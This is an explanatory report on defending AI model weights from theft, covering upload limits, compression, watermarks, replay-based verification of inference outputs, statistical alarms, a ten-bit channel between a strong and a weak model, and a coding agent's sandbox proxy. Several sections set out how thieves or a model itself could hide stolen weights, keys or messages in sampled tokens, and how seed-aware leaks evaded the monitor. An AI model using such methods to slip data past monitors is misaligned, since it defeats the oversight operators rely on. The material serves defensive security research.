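S can also be smaller than the file on the disk, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days. The estimate extrapolates from tests of how well compressed models with up to 7 billion parameters performed to a hypothetical model with 1.8 trillion. Still, it suggests that RAND was right to tell developers to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size, and that a tenth may not be cautious enough.

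Brown and colleagues recommend upload limits as one of the most straightforward defences, along with monitoring for unusual activity. Servers that run a model do one predictable job, which makes odd behaviour easier to see, but their workload varies a lot, which can hide an intruder. Brown and colleagues also trained a small model to be harder to compress, with a modest gain of 3–10%. Greenblatt had mentioned the idea of continually rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this and found that an attacker could get around it.

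The researchers most favoured forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy was made. Adding the marks takes few resources, and in tests they survived further training, though the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove them on purpose. A watermark helps the company recognise a stolen copy and find out which site it came from, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

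Pictures, speech and video take up far more room than text. Brown and colleagues made rough assumptions about how much an average user might receive in a day. The last column of the table shows how many users it would take, under these assumptions, for a service's daily output to equal a terabyte of weights.

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Users needed for 1 terabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
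| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 33 million |
| Also one image | 1.5 megabytes | 650,000 |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 33,000 |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 870 |

An upload limit that lets 870 people watch half an hour of generated video has to be as high as one that serves text to a large country. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on separate machines from the systems that produce the final media. The language model's machines then need to send out only text or something similarly compact, so the tight limit can be applied to them. This protects the language model's weights, but the video generator's weights, which may also be worth stealing, remain on machines with a very high upload limit.

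Small models have the same problem. Greenblatt noted that companies build some of their cheaper models to generate huge amounts of text, so these models produce much more output relative to their size than the flagship does. If 1% of a terabyte of daily output carried stolen weights, a 20-gigabyte model could be copied out in two days. Companies may not mind losing such a model as long as only the largest ones are dangerous. RAND warned that if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities, the whole approach might "cease to be tenable".

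### Exits outside the limit

The formula assumes that all data leaves through the limited connection. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a thumbnail, so someone could bypass any upload limit by carrying one out of the building. Greenblatt listed physical routes such as staff smuggling out storage or attackers drilling through the wall, and considered a small robot hidden in the building during construction. He thought forcing thieves to use such methods would be a big improvement.

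Extra copies are a more ordinary danger. Companies copy weights to open a new data centre or to run the model on a partner's machines, and RAND noted that a thief needs only one less-secure copy, even if security is otherwise comprehensive. RAND wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. Thiergart and colleagues' physical media need similar care, since every encrypted drive that leaves an enclave carries weights or other valuable data past the upload cap with the company's approval.

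Greenblatt thought engineers could keep covert channels, such as the timing of messages, negligible compared with the main traffic. That seems reasonable for weights, since a thief would need 2,500 years to send them out through a covert channel at the threshold for what the Orange Book calls "high" bandwidth.

### Harm that needs only a few bits

Even RAND's limit of 5% of the weights a year, or 137 megabytes a day, would let out more than four million 256-bit keys a day. A limit a thousand times stricter would still let out four thousand keys a day, and it would restrict the model to about 46 answers of 500 words a day.

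Some of an AI company's most valuable knowledge is small too. A model's architecture, or overall design, is much smaller than its weights, and RAND observed that it could leave "in the mind of an engineer". A later RAND report makes the same point about algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training cheaper or models better, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A rival with enough computing power could use these insights to train its own model without stealing any weights.

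Commands to outside systems and messages to other agents also fit well under any limit that allows a model to answer questions.

Greenblatt worried that attackers might break into the data centre and run the model there without supervision, sending out only the results rather than the weights. He thought this would probably be considerably less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. The company keeps the machines and can turn them off once it finds out.

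## Checking model outputs for hidden weights

Greenblatt had to guess f, the share of a service's output that a thief can use to carry stolen data unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues put an upper limit on f by rerunning some of the service's answers on a separate machine and looking for words that the model shouldn't have produced. This is possible because language models are much more repeatable than they seem to users.

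### Random choices that can be repeated

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and code called the sampler uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 50%, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 20%. One common method divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths, so "mat" runs from 0 to 0.5, "sofa" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "roof" from 0.8 to 1. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.62, it picks "sofa".

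Computers usually generate such numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the 0.62 and should get "sofa" again if they run the same model on the same text.

Running the same model twice on the same input doesn't always produce the same output, because computers round numbers as they calculate. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds up long lists depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, are even more sensitive, because a tiny difference can send a token through a different part.

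These rounding errors rarely change the sampled token. If rounding moves the boundary between "mat" and "sofa" from 0.5 to 0.5001, a draw of 0.62 still gives "sofa". Only a draw between the two boundaries, such as 0.50005, gives "sofa" on one machine and "mat" on the other.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when two machines used the same seed. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Whole answers match less often because a single different token breaks the match. In one test from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the original token for token.

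Engineers can remove most of the remaining variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Any mismatch would then mean something had gone wrong, so a thief could not pass off hidden weights as harmless variation. But this requires the same model, software and type of chip on both machines, and Karvonen and colleagues expect that many real services will be too varied to meet this requirement.

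### Replaying answers on a second server

Rinberg and colleagues propose a design in which customers never connect directly to the inference server. A gateway passes prompts in and answers out, and records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact version of the model and its code. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and replays them with a trusted copy of the model. If the results differ too much, the company's security team investigates.

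The verification server takes the answer that the customer received and works out, at each position, which token it would have picked next given the text up to that point. A single harmless mismatch therefore counts only once. If the server wrote a new answer instead, that answer would diverge from the original after one mismatch ("the cat slept on the mat" and "the cat slept on the sofa" lead to different stories), and every later token would look wrong.

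Checking an existing answer also takes less computing time than generating one, because the model can process all the token positions in parallel instead of finishing each token before starting the next.

### The score and the threshold

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with the same seed, allowing for rounding errors. Counting mismatches would be simpler, but it would treat a near-tie between two words the same as a word that makes no sense.

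Their main estimator, Token-DiFR, is for a sampling method called the Gumbel-Max trick. The model gives each token a raw score, the seed determines a random bonus for each token, and the sampler picks the token with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the token i with the largest value of

ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the raw score, g<sub>i</sub> is the bonus and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. The verification server recalculates these totals and measures the gap Δ between the winner and the token that the customer received.

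Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write the resulting likelihood score as

log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Suppose that σ is 1 and the verification server's totals are 7.31 for "mat", 7.30 for "sofa" and 2.30 for "roof". If the customer received "mat", the gap is zero and the score is −0.69, the highest possible. "Sofa" scores −0.70, which is almost as good. "Roof" has a gap of 5.01 and scores about −8.5.

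The company then sets a threshold, τ. With τ at −5, "mat" and "sofa" pass and "roof" fails. A stricter threshold leaves a thief fewer tokens to choose from but wrongly flags more legitimate tokens.

The score is flawed because, on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test for tokens that fail the threshold, based on their rank in the model's raw scores before the random bonus. A failing token near the top of that ranking counts as "suspicious", and one further down counts as "dangerous". If the cutoff is the top eight, a thief who uses suspicious tokens has at most eight options at each position, which can encode at most three bits.

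### Getting caught or leaking slowly

A thief who sends a token that fails the check risks an alarm. One who sends only tokens that pass has very few to choose from. If A<sub>t</sub>(τ) is the set of tokens that would pass at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> |A<sub>t</sub>(τ)|

bits without failing, where the vertical bars mean the number of tokens in the set. Take an answer of 500 tokens in which 490 positions allow one token and ten allow two. The 490 positions carry nothing, and the other ten carry one bit each. With no check at all, a thief could choose from the whole vocabulary at every position, which is worth about 16 bits a token or 8,000 bits in total.

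The same counting gives the main theorem. Suppose the check rejects any answer that is too improbable, with a limit of r bits per token. (An outcome with a probability of 2<sup>−k</sup> is k bits improbable.) An answer of L tokens then passes only if an honest server using that seed would produce it with a probability of at least 2<sup>−rL</sup>. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2<sup>rL</sup> different answers can pass. If S is the set of answers that pass and r′ is the number of bits per token that the thief leaks without being caught, then

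r′ ≤ log<sub>2</sub>|S| / L ≤ r.

With r set to 0.1, a 500-token answer can leak at most 50 bits. This limit holds however the thief encodes the data, even if an outside accomplice knows the seed. In practice, S is often much smaller than the theorem's upper bound.

Keeping the seed from the thief should reduce the leak further. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the leak is at most about p × log<sub>2</sub> q bits per token if the server has to commit to each token before it can work out the randomness for the next, and can't search through many alternatives. Here p is the chance that a position has more than one permitted token, and q is the number of tokens permitted at such a position. If one position in 20 allows two tokens, the limit is about 0.05 bits per token.

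### The exfiltration game

Rinberg and colleagues use a game between a thief and a warden to work out how often a thief would succeed against a company that inspects only some of its traffic. The thief has one accomplice inside the inference server and another outside who poses as a customer. The insider knows a random n-bit secret m, which the outsider has to figure out.

In each of M exchanges, the outsider sends a prompt and a seed, and the insider returns either the honest answer or a doctored one. The warden can inspect up to B<sub>I</sub> answers and raise up to B<sub>A</sub> alarms. The warden wins by raising an alarm on a doctored answer. The thief wins if the outsider correctly names m at the end, or if the warden exceeds either budget. The limit on alarms stops the warden from winning by flagging everything.

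If the answers that escape an alarm can carry at most C bits in total, the thief's chance of winning is at most

(M − B<sub>I</sub>) / M + 2<sup>C − n</sup> + exp(−B<sub>I</sub> × D(B<sub>A</sub>/B<sub>I</sub> ‖ α)).

The fraction at the start is the chance that the warden doesn't inspect a particular answer. The middle term is the chance of guessing the part of the secret that didn't get through. The last term covers the risk that false alarms use up the budget too early. Here α is the false-positive rate, and D measures how far the share of alarms the budget allows lies above α.

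For a company that inspects 1% of its answers, the fraction at the start of the formula is 0.99, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. This is because the game lets the thief put the entire secret into one answer and hope that the warden doesn't inspect it. A terabyte of weights can't fit into one answer, so a real weight thief has to doctor many. If 1% of all answers are doctored, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But a password or an encryption key might fit into a single answer, and in that case the formula's pessimistic 0.99 is about right.

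### Results on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They scored about 250,000 honest tokens generated from 500 prompts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. The check was slightly less effective with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

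The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) in the abstract but as 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The smaller figure is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent, so 10<sup>−2</sup> on them means 0.01%. At 1%, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in 20 would contain any.

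Rinberg and colleagues also make an error in their units. They say that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day would take about one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check. Their figures are consistent if they meant gigabytes, because the check lowers f in the theft-time formula from 1 to 0.005, and 1 / (0.005 × 1) = 200 days.

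The figure of 200 may overstate the benefit, because it compares the check with no defence at all. A thief who used the full 16 bits per token would be sending gibberish, which much simpler filters would catch, and a thief who already kept the answers readable would have less capacity for the check to remove. On the other hand, the 0.5% is an upper limit, and reaching it would take a nearly perfect code and detailed knowledge of the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller.

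Even so, 0.5% of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. At that rate, seven answers are enough to leak a 256-bit key.

### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave each company to decide how many bad scores justify an alarm. That number is hard to choose because some tokens in honest answers also score badly. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 250 honest answers containing 70,000 tokens in total would produce about seven false flags.

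Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. They simulated thieves who didn't know the seed and thieves who did. Knowing the seed let thieves make their changes look more like rounding errors. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the harmless streams of 250 answers, and it never caught the thieves who didn't know the seed.

Their own method combines weak evidence from many answers. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and works like a gambler's stake. Before each answer, the monitor can bet that the answer will contain a mismatch of a kind that rounding errors seldom cause. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain one. With the largest bet the method allows, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. Honest answers don't increase the stake on average, since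 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. But four answers in a row with such a mismatch would raise it from 1 to more than 900.

The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 200. A stake that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the chance that they misjudged the honest rate, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The full method averages seven such stakes, which use stricter and looser definitions of a suspicious mismatch.

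The check never gave a false alarm in the tests, and in every simulated stream it caught the thieves who didn't know the seed. The last column of the table shows roughly how many answers those thieves would need to send a 256-bit key, given the average answer length and the estimated leak rate.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest answers with at least one difference | Typical number of answers before the alarm | Answers needed to leak a key |
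|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 12 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 8 |

An alarm that goes off after 14 answers protects weights very well, because stealing them takes billions of answers. However, three of the four models would already have leaked a key before the alarm.

Thieves who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor detected the faster leaks from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B but missed nearly all of those from OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last two are mixture-of-experts models and produce more mismatches even when no one is leaking data, which makes leaks easier to hide, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. One leak that the monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B ran at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service that writes 100 billion words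 a day would take more than five years to leak a terabyte, and leaking a key would take about 30 answers.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model, the hardware and the software stay as they were when the company measured the honest rate. The company must also know the server is clean when it takes that measurement, which may be hard to establish after a break-in.

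### What the company has to trust

The design assumes that the thief controls only the inference server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verification server on isolated hardware, perhaps with several copies run by separate teams. This server doesn't have to be fast, so its code can be simple and engineers can watch closely for changes. It holds a copy of the weights and could leak them too, but it only needs to send out its verdicts, so it can work under a very tight upload limit.

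The records have to be complete and accurate. If the thief can send an answer that the gateway doesn't log, or swap the logged answer for an honest one, the replay won't detect the theft. Rinberg and colleagues propose using cryptographic fingerprints to reveal later changes to the log, and having the gateway block any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request. The verification server must also pick records unpredictably, or the thief will hide the stolen data in records it won't check.

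The paper is less clear about who may choose the seed. In the game, the thief's outside accomplice chooses it, but the listed assumptions say the thief has no influence over it. At least the inference server must not influence the seed, because it could send information through its choice of seeds and every answer would still pass the replay.

The bounds also leave out covert channels such as the timing of replies. Rinberg and colleagues suggest partly addressing these channels by sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths.

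Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods on it. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from when hiding weights in the output.

### What the checking costs

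Replaying an answer is 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, and a company worried only about bulk theft needs to replay very few of its answers. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If a thief doctored 1% of them, the company could be 99% sure of catching at least 1,000 by checking about 108,000 messages, roughly one in 4,600.

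Stopping a small secret from leaving would mean checking every answer before releasing it. Given the speed of a replay, this would add roughly 10% to 33% to the compute needed to generate the text. Customers would also have to wait for the check instead of watching the answer appear word by word.

A company could avoid trusting a second server with the weights by having the first server produce a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly. This is still far too slow for a chatbot. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one inference with Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. The proof covered only five chunks of the calculation, sampled at random from 163. An ordinary processor could verify it in 46 seconds without the weights.

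Replays also find faults, which gives companies another reason to pay for them. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when a service had quietly compressed its model to 4-bit precision, a common way to save money. They cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### When the model is the sender

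A replay shows whether the server ran the model faithfully, but not whether the model's answer was safe to release. Suppose a model writes a recipe and hides a password in it. The verification server runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed, gets the same recipe and flags none of the tokens.

| What happens | Does the replay match? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters tokens to hide stolen data | No, except where rounding errors could explain the change |
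| An intruder swaps in a different model | Usually not |
| An instruction planted in the prompt makes the model reveal a password | Yes |
| The model hides a message of its own in the answer | Yes |

Tighter thresholds, secret seeds and perfectly repeatable software don't help against a message that the model itself writes, because they only make it harder for the server to send something other than what the model would have written. Cryptographic proofs of the calculation have the same limit.

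For weights, the gap may not matter much yet. A model's weights don't normally appear in its input as text it could copy into an answer. To send them out, the model would have to get them into its input, for example by using a tool to read the file, and then write out an enormous amount of data, which an upload limit would slow down. A short secret in the prompt is easier to leak because it is already in the input and takes little text to write out.

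Replaying the answers with a different model that the company trusts wouldn't solve the problem either. Two models often choose different tokens for innocent reasons, even with the same seed, so one altered token would be hard to spot among the many mismatches. It stands out when the same model is replayed because that model's output is almost perfectly repeatable.

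## Answers of ten bits from a strong model to a weak one

Replaying answers can't catch a message that the model itself writes, but a limit on the number of bits applies whoever the sender is. However, a strong model that can send out almost nothing may not be worth running. Roy Rinberg, who led the work on replays, also led a test of how much a strong model can still help under a very tight limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) let a strong model send a weaker one only ten yes-or-no answers about each problem.

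### A weak model outside the limit

The strong model was Claude Opus 4.5 and the weak one Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, Anthropic. In the proposed design, Opus runs behind a strict output limit, which makes its weights slower to steal. Haiku runs outside the limit as a gateway, where it receives users' requests and writes the replies. Each problem goes through five steps:

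1. The user's problem goes to both models.
2. Haiku writes a solution and ten yes-or-no questions about it.
3. Opus works on the problem and answers each question with yes or no.
4. The ten answers cross the limit, at one bit each.
5. Haiku revises its solution and sends it to the user.

Haiku writes all ten questions at once, so unlike a player of Twenty Questions, it can't use one answer to choose the next question.

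The questions needn't add to the outgoing traffic. They can travel inwards over a data diode, or a second copy of Haiku next to Opus can generate the same ones. The second option works only if the two copies match exactly, because otherwise Opus may answer a question that the outer copy never asked. If an operator can't arrange either, sending a compressed record of the exchange can keep the two sides synchronized. In a test on 90 exchanges, these records averaged about 720 bits, or 72 times the original ten-bit allowance.

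Rinberg and colleagues also imagine several layers, with stricter limits for more capable models. This helps only if more capable models are more dangerous. If every model above a certain size is equally dangerous, the gateway model needs a tight limit too, so it can't write long replies. A reader suggested the same arrangement for an untrusted strong model and a trusted weak one in the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, and Rinberg agreed.

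### Ten bits against 18,000

Opus typically takes 1,083 tokens to answer a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each token, if chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,277, carries about 16.6 bits, so the whole answer is roughly 18,000 bits. The compression ratio is ten bits divided by this total, or about 0.0006.

The comparison makes the ten-bit method look better than it is, because real text is predictable and can be sent in fewer than 16.6 bits a token. Arithmetic coding, a lossless compression method, uses fewer bits for more likely tokens. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The receiver runs the same language model to get the same probabilities and recovers the exact text.

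On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, arithmetic coding with a small open model reached a compression ratio of 0.18. Adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on one topic, halved the ratio to 0.09. When a program chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone, the ratio was 0.10, even though the program picked the right topic only 55% of the time.

If the exact wording doesn't matter, Opus can rewrite its solution as briefly as possible before compressing it. The rewrite is harder to compress per character because it leaves out predictable phrases such as "Step 1", but it is so much shorter that the total compressed size still falls by about half. Picking the most compressible of ten rewrites improved the ratio slightly more, to 0.034. Selecting answers for compressibility hardly changed their accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether people found the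 short versions as clear.

| What leaves for one AIME problem | Compression ratio | Approximate bits | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, uncompressed | 1 | 18,000 | Opus's exact words |
| Full answer, compressed without loss | 0.073 | 1,300 | Opus's exact words |
| Short rewrite, compressed | 0.039 | 700 | A brief version of Opus's solution |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 | 10 | Haiku's revised solution |

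*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a service whose daily text output is as large as its model. It estimates that stealing the model would take at least one day without compression, about ten days with lossless compression, and about 20 with short rewrites. Ten-bit answers would raise the minimum to 250 days if they always worked, but the post calls the method "not ready to be put into production".

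### When Haiku answers its own questions

The researchers tried eight sets of problems. They looked at problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger Claude model had got right, and measured the share that Haiku got right after the exchange. This recovery rate was 23–72% on the easier sets and 7–38% on the harder ones.

Some of that improvement might come from Haiku looking at its work again. To measure this, the researchers ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus. The table gives average recovery rates over three runs.

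| Set | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 |
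| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 |

The control did as well or better on algebra, GPQA and AIME. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Over three runs, Haiku succeeded in 26 of 36 attempts with Opus's answers and in 24 with its own. When the researchers allowed 100 questions instead of ten, the success rate fell from 72% to 56%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

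Across all eight sets, Haiku solved about 118 of the 557 problems (21%) per run with Opus's answers and 107 (19%) with its own, so most of the recovery didn't depend on Opus. Nearly all of the difference came from geometry and the school word problems, with about five extra problems each.

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that asking questions explains most of the gain on the easier sets, but argue that the strong model's answers matter more on the harder ones. The table gives little support for this. The larger gains on hard problems came from a variant in which Opus also wrote the questions, which raised recovery to 51.5% on MBPP and 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. Those questions would have to leave the sandbox as text, which takes far more than ten bits and can itself contain hints.

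The paper is also inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct answers, which a real service would not have. According to the main text it could, but according to an appendix it relied on its own solution. In a variant that certainly had no answer key, and in which the exchange could also end early, the average recovery rate was 22.0% with Opus's answers and 21.9% with Haiku's. With a different rule for ending early, the rates were 22.6% and 20.8%.

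### Luck, second looks and wrong answers

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem. When Haiku retried AIME problems it had previously solved, it got 59% of them wrong. Failures can be as accidental as those successes, so a second attempt will fix some of them without help. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found something similar with models compressed to save memory. Repeated attempts recovered answers that a model could already produce some of the time, but not answers beyond its ability.

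In algebra, Haiku fixed about 45% of the problems that all three Claude models had failed, compared with 28% of those that a stronger model had solved. If the recoveries came from Opus's knowledge, Haiku should have fixed a larger share of the problems that a stronger model had solved.

The transcripts also support this. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered yes to every question, so no answer identified a mistake. In one published example, Haiku had to add a 10% tax to the nonfood items on a shopping list. The food cost $5 and the other items cost $10, or $11 with tax, so the correct total was $16. Haiku asked whether $16 was correct, and Opus wrongly answered no. Haiku's revised answer was still $16, but the paper credits Opus with exposing an arithmetic error.

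An AIME example has the same problem. Haiku had to count certain cubic polynomials, and Opus twice answered incorrectly that one coefficient could not take all 41 values. The correct count is 18 × 41 = 738. Haiku reached it despite Opus's two wrong answers, which the paper describes as corrections.

Other transcripts do look like a transfer of knowledge. In one word problem, somebody pressed a button "10 times more" than a friend. Haiku interpreted this as adding ten times the friend's total, and a single no from Opus identified the misreading. In 37% of the recoveries, Opus confirmed most of Haiku's solution and corrected one or two misconceptions in this way.

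The researchers repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in place of Haiku. Opus's answers beat the control on all seven sets tested, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Ten bits can probably transfer some useful knowledge, though much less than the headline figures suggest.

### Better questions and longer advice

The Claude 4.5 models date from late 2025, and a newer model might make better use of ten answers by asking better questions. If the chance of a yes is p, an answer carries on average

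H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. This equals one bit when yes and no are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits when the chance of a yes is 90%. Ten questions of the second kind yield fewer than five bits.

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested newer models on this skill. Each model had to identify one document among N with exactly log<sub>2</sub> N questions, which means ten questions for 1,024 documents. Kimi K3 asked questions that split the remaining documents almost evenly, and it won 82% of its games. Claude Opus 5 asked narrower questions and fell 2.4 bits short with 1,024 documents, so it had to guess among about five.

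Weak questioning may be fixable. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) found that 14.6% of the questions OpenAI's GPT-4o asked in a version of Battleship could not reveal anything new. Nearly all such questions disappeared when a program estimated how informative each candidate question would be before choosing one.

Written advice seems to help much more than yes-or-no answers. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a product in which Haiku 4.5 can consult the newer Opus 4.6, which typically replies with a plan of 400–700 tokens. Consulting Opus raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Before compression, such a plan is roughly 6,600 to 11,600 bits.

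*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) let Google's Gemini 3 Flash consult the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro in writing up to four times per task. This closed 44–81% of the gap between the two models on three sets of agent tasks. On the bug-fixing tasks, Flash solved 18% alone and 48% with advice, while Pro solved 62%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the ten-bit results. Neither test had the weak model advise itself, so a second look at the task may also explain part of these gains.

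### Tasks that don't fit

If Haiku always responds the same way to the same answers, ten bits can lead it to at most 1,024 different replies to a given problem. Haiku can solve the problem only if one of those replies is correct. None will be if the task needs a long piece of new text that Haiku couldn't write itself, such as a complicated program or a translation from a language it doesn't know.

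Rinberg and colleagues give the example of finding the first five decimal places of √17. They argue that no series of yes-or-no questions would help a model that can't do the calculation. In principle, 17 well-chosen questions would be enough, but ten would not, because five decimal places have 100,000 possible values, or 16.6 bits.

A weak model will find it hard to get even a small answer if it doesn't know what to ask. On one algebra problem, Haiku asked about every step of its working and Opus confirmed them all, but Haiku had set the problem up wrong and never asked about the setup. On programming problems, Haiku often asked about coding style and unusual inputs instead of the bug.

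For some tasks, sending the answer itself uses the bits better than answering yes-or-no questions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could send its answer in ten bits. Opus's yes-or-no answers fixed about two of the 34 AIME problems in the table. Sending the answer should fix nearly all of them, since a stronger model had already solved them. A GPQA answer needs only two bits. However, the user would get the answer without the reasoning, and Haiku might not be able to explain it.

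The weak model can also write several drafts and have the strong one choose among them. Choosing among eight drafts takes only three bits, but one of them has to be good. The researchers tried this and found that it made responses longer, which cancelled the savings. They also suggest letting the strong model send a short hint, such as the name of a method.

Creative writing and personal advice are even harder to judge, because they often have no correct answer for the strong model to confirm. The researchers tested only problems with checkable answers.

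A working service would also have to detect when the exchange had failed. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* proposes that the strong model send compressed text whenever it can detect that the weak one hasn't recovered the answer. On hard AIME problems, this fallback would be needed about 93% of the time. If the fallback were a 700-bit rewrite, the average would be about 660 bits per problem, only slightly less than sending the rewrite every time.

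## Approved-destination lists for coding agents and test environments

A coding agent needs to send more than ten bits to do its job, so operators usually restrict where its traffic can go rather than how much it can send. They block all destinations by default and permit only those on an allowlist.

Anthropic documents one such system in detail, the sandbox for its coding agent Claude Code. The agent runs on a developer's computer and works largely through shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs. The sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the operating system enforces its limits on each command and any program the command starts, regardless of the command's purpose.

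### One request, from the command to the network

Say a developer asks Claude Code to add a library to a web project. Claude runs npm, a program that downloads JavaScript packages from registry.npmjs.org.

Inside the sandbox, npm can't connect directly to the registry. On Linux, it runs in a separate network environment with no link to the computer's own network. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, and Claude Code gives each command the settings it needs to connect to the proxy.

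The proxy checks the domain npm requested against its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so the first request to the registry matches neither list, and npm waits while the developer decides whether to allow it. Answering "Yes" allows the domain for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in later sessions too. Under a stricter setting, the proxy blocks every unlisted domain without prompting the developer.

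The proxy looks up the registry's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, only after the name has passed. The order matters because a lookup sends a message to an outside server. Programs in Claude Code's sandbox can't send DNS queries out themselves.

The proxy also checks the result of each name lookup and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as that of the developer's own computer. Without this check, whoever controlled an approved name could point it at a private address. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

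If everything passes, the proxy relays the encrypted traffic between npm and the registry, normally without reading it.

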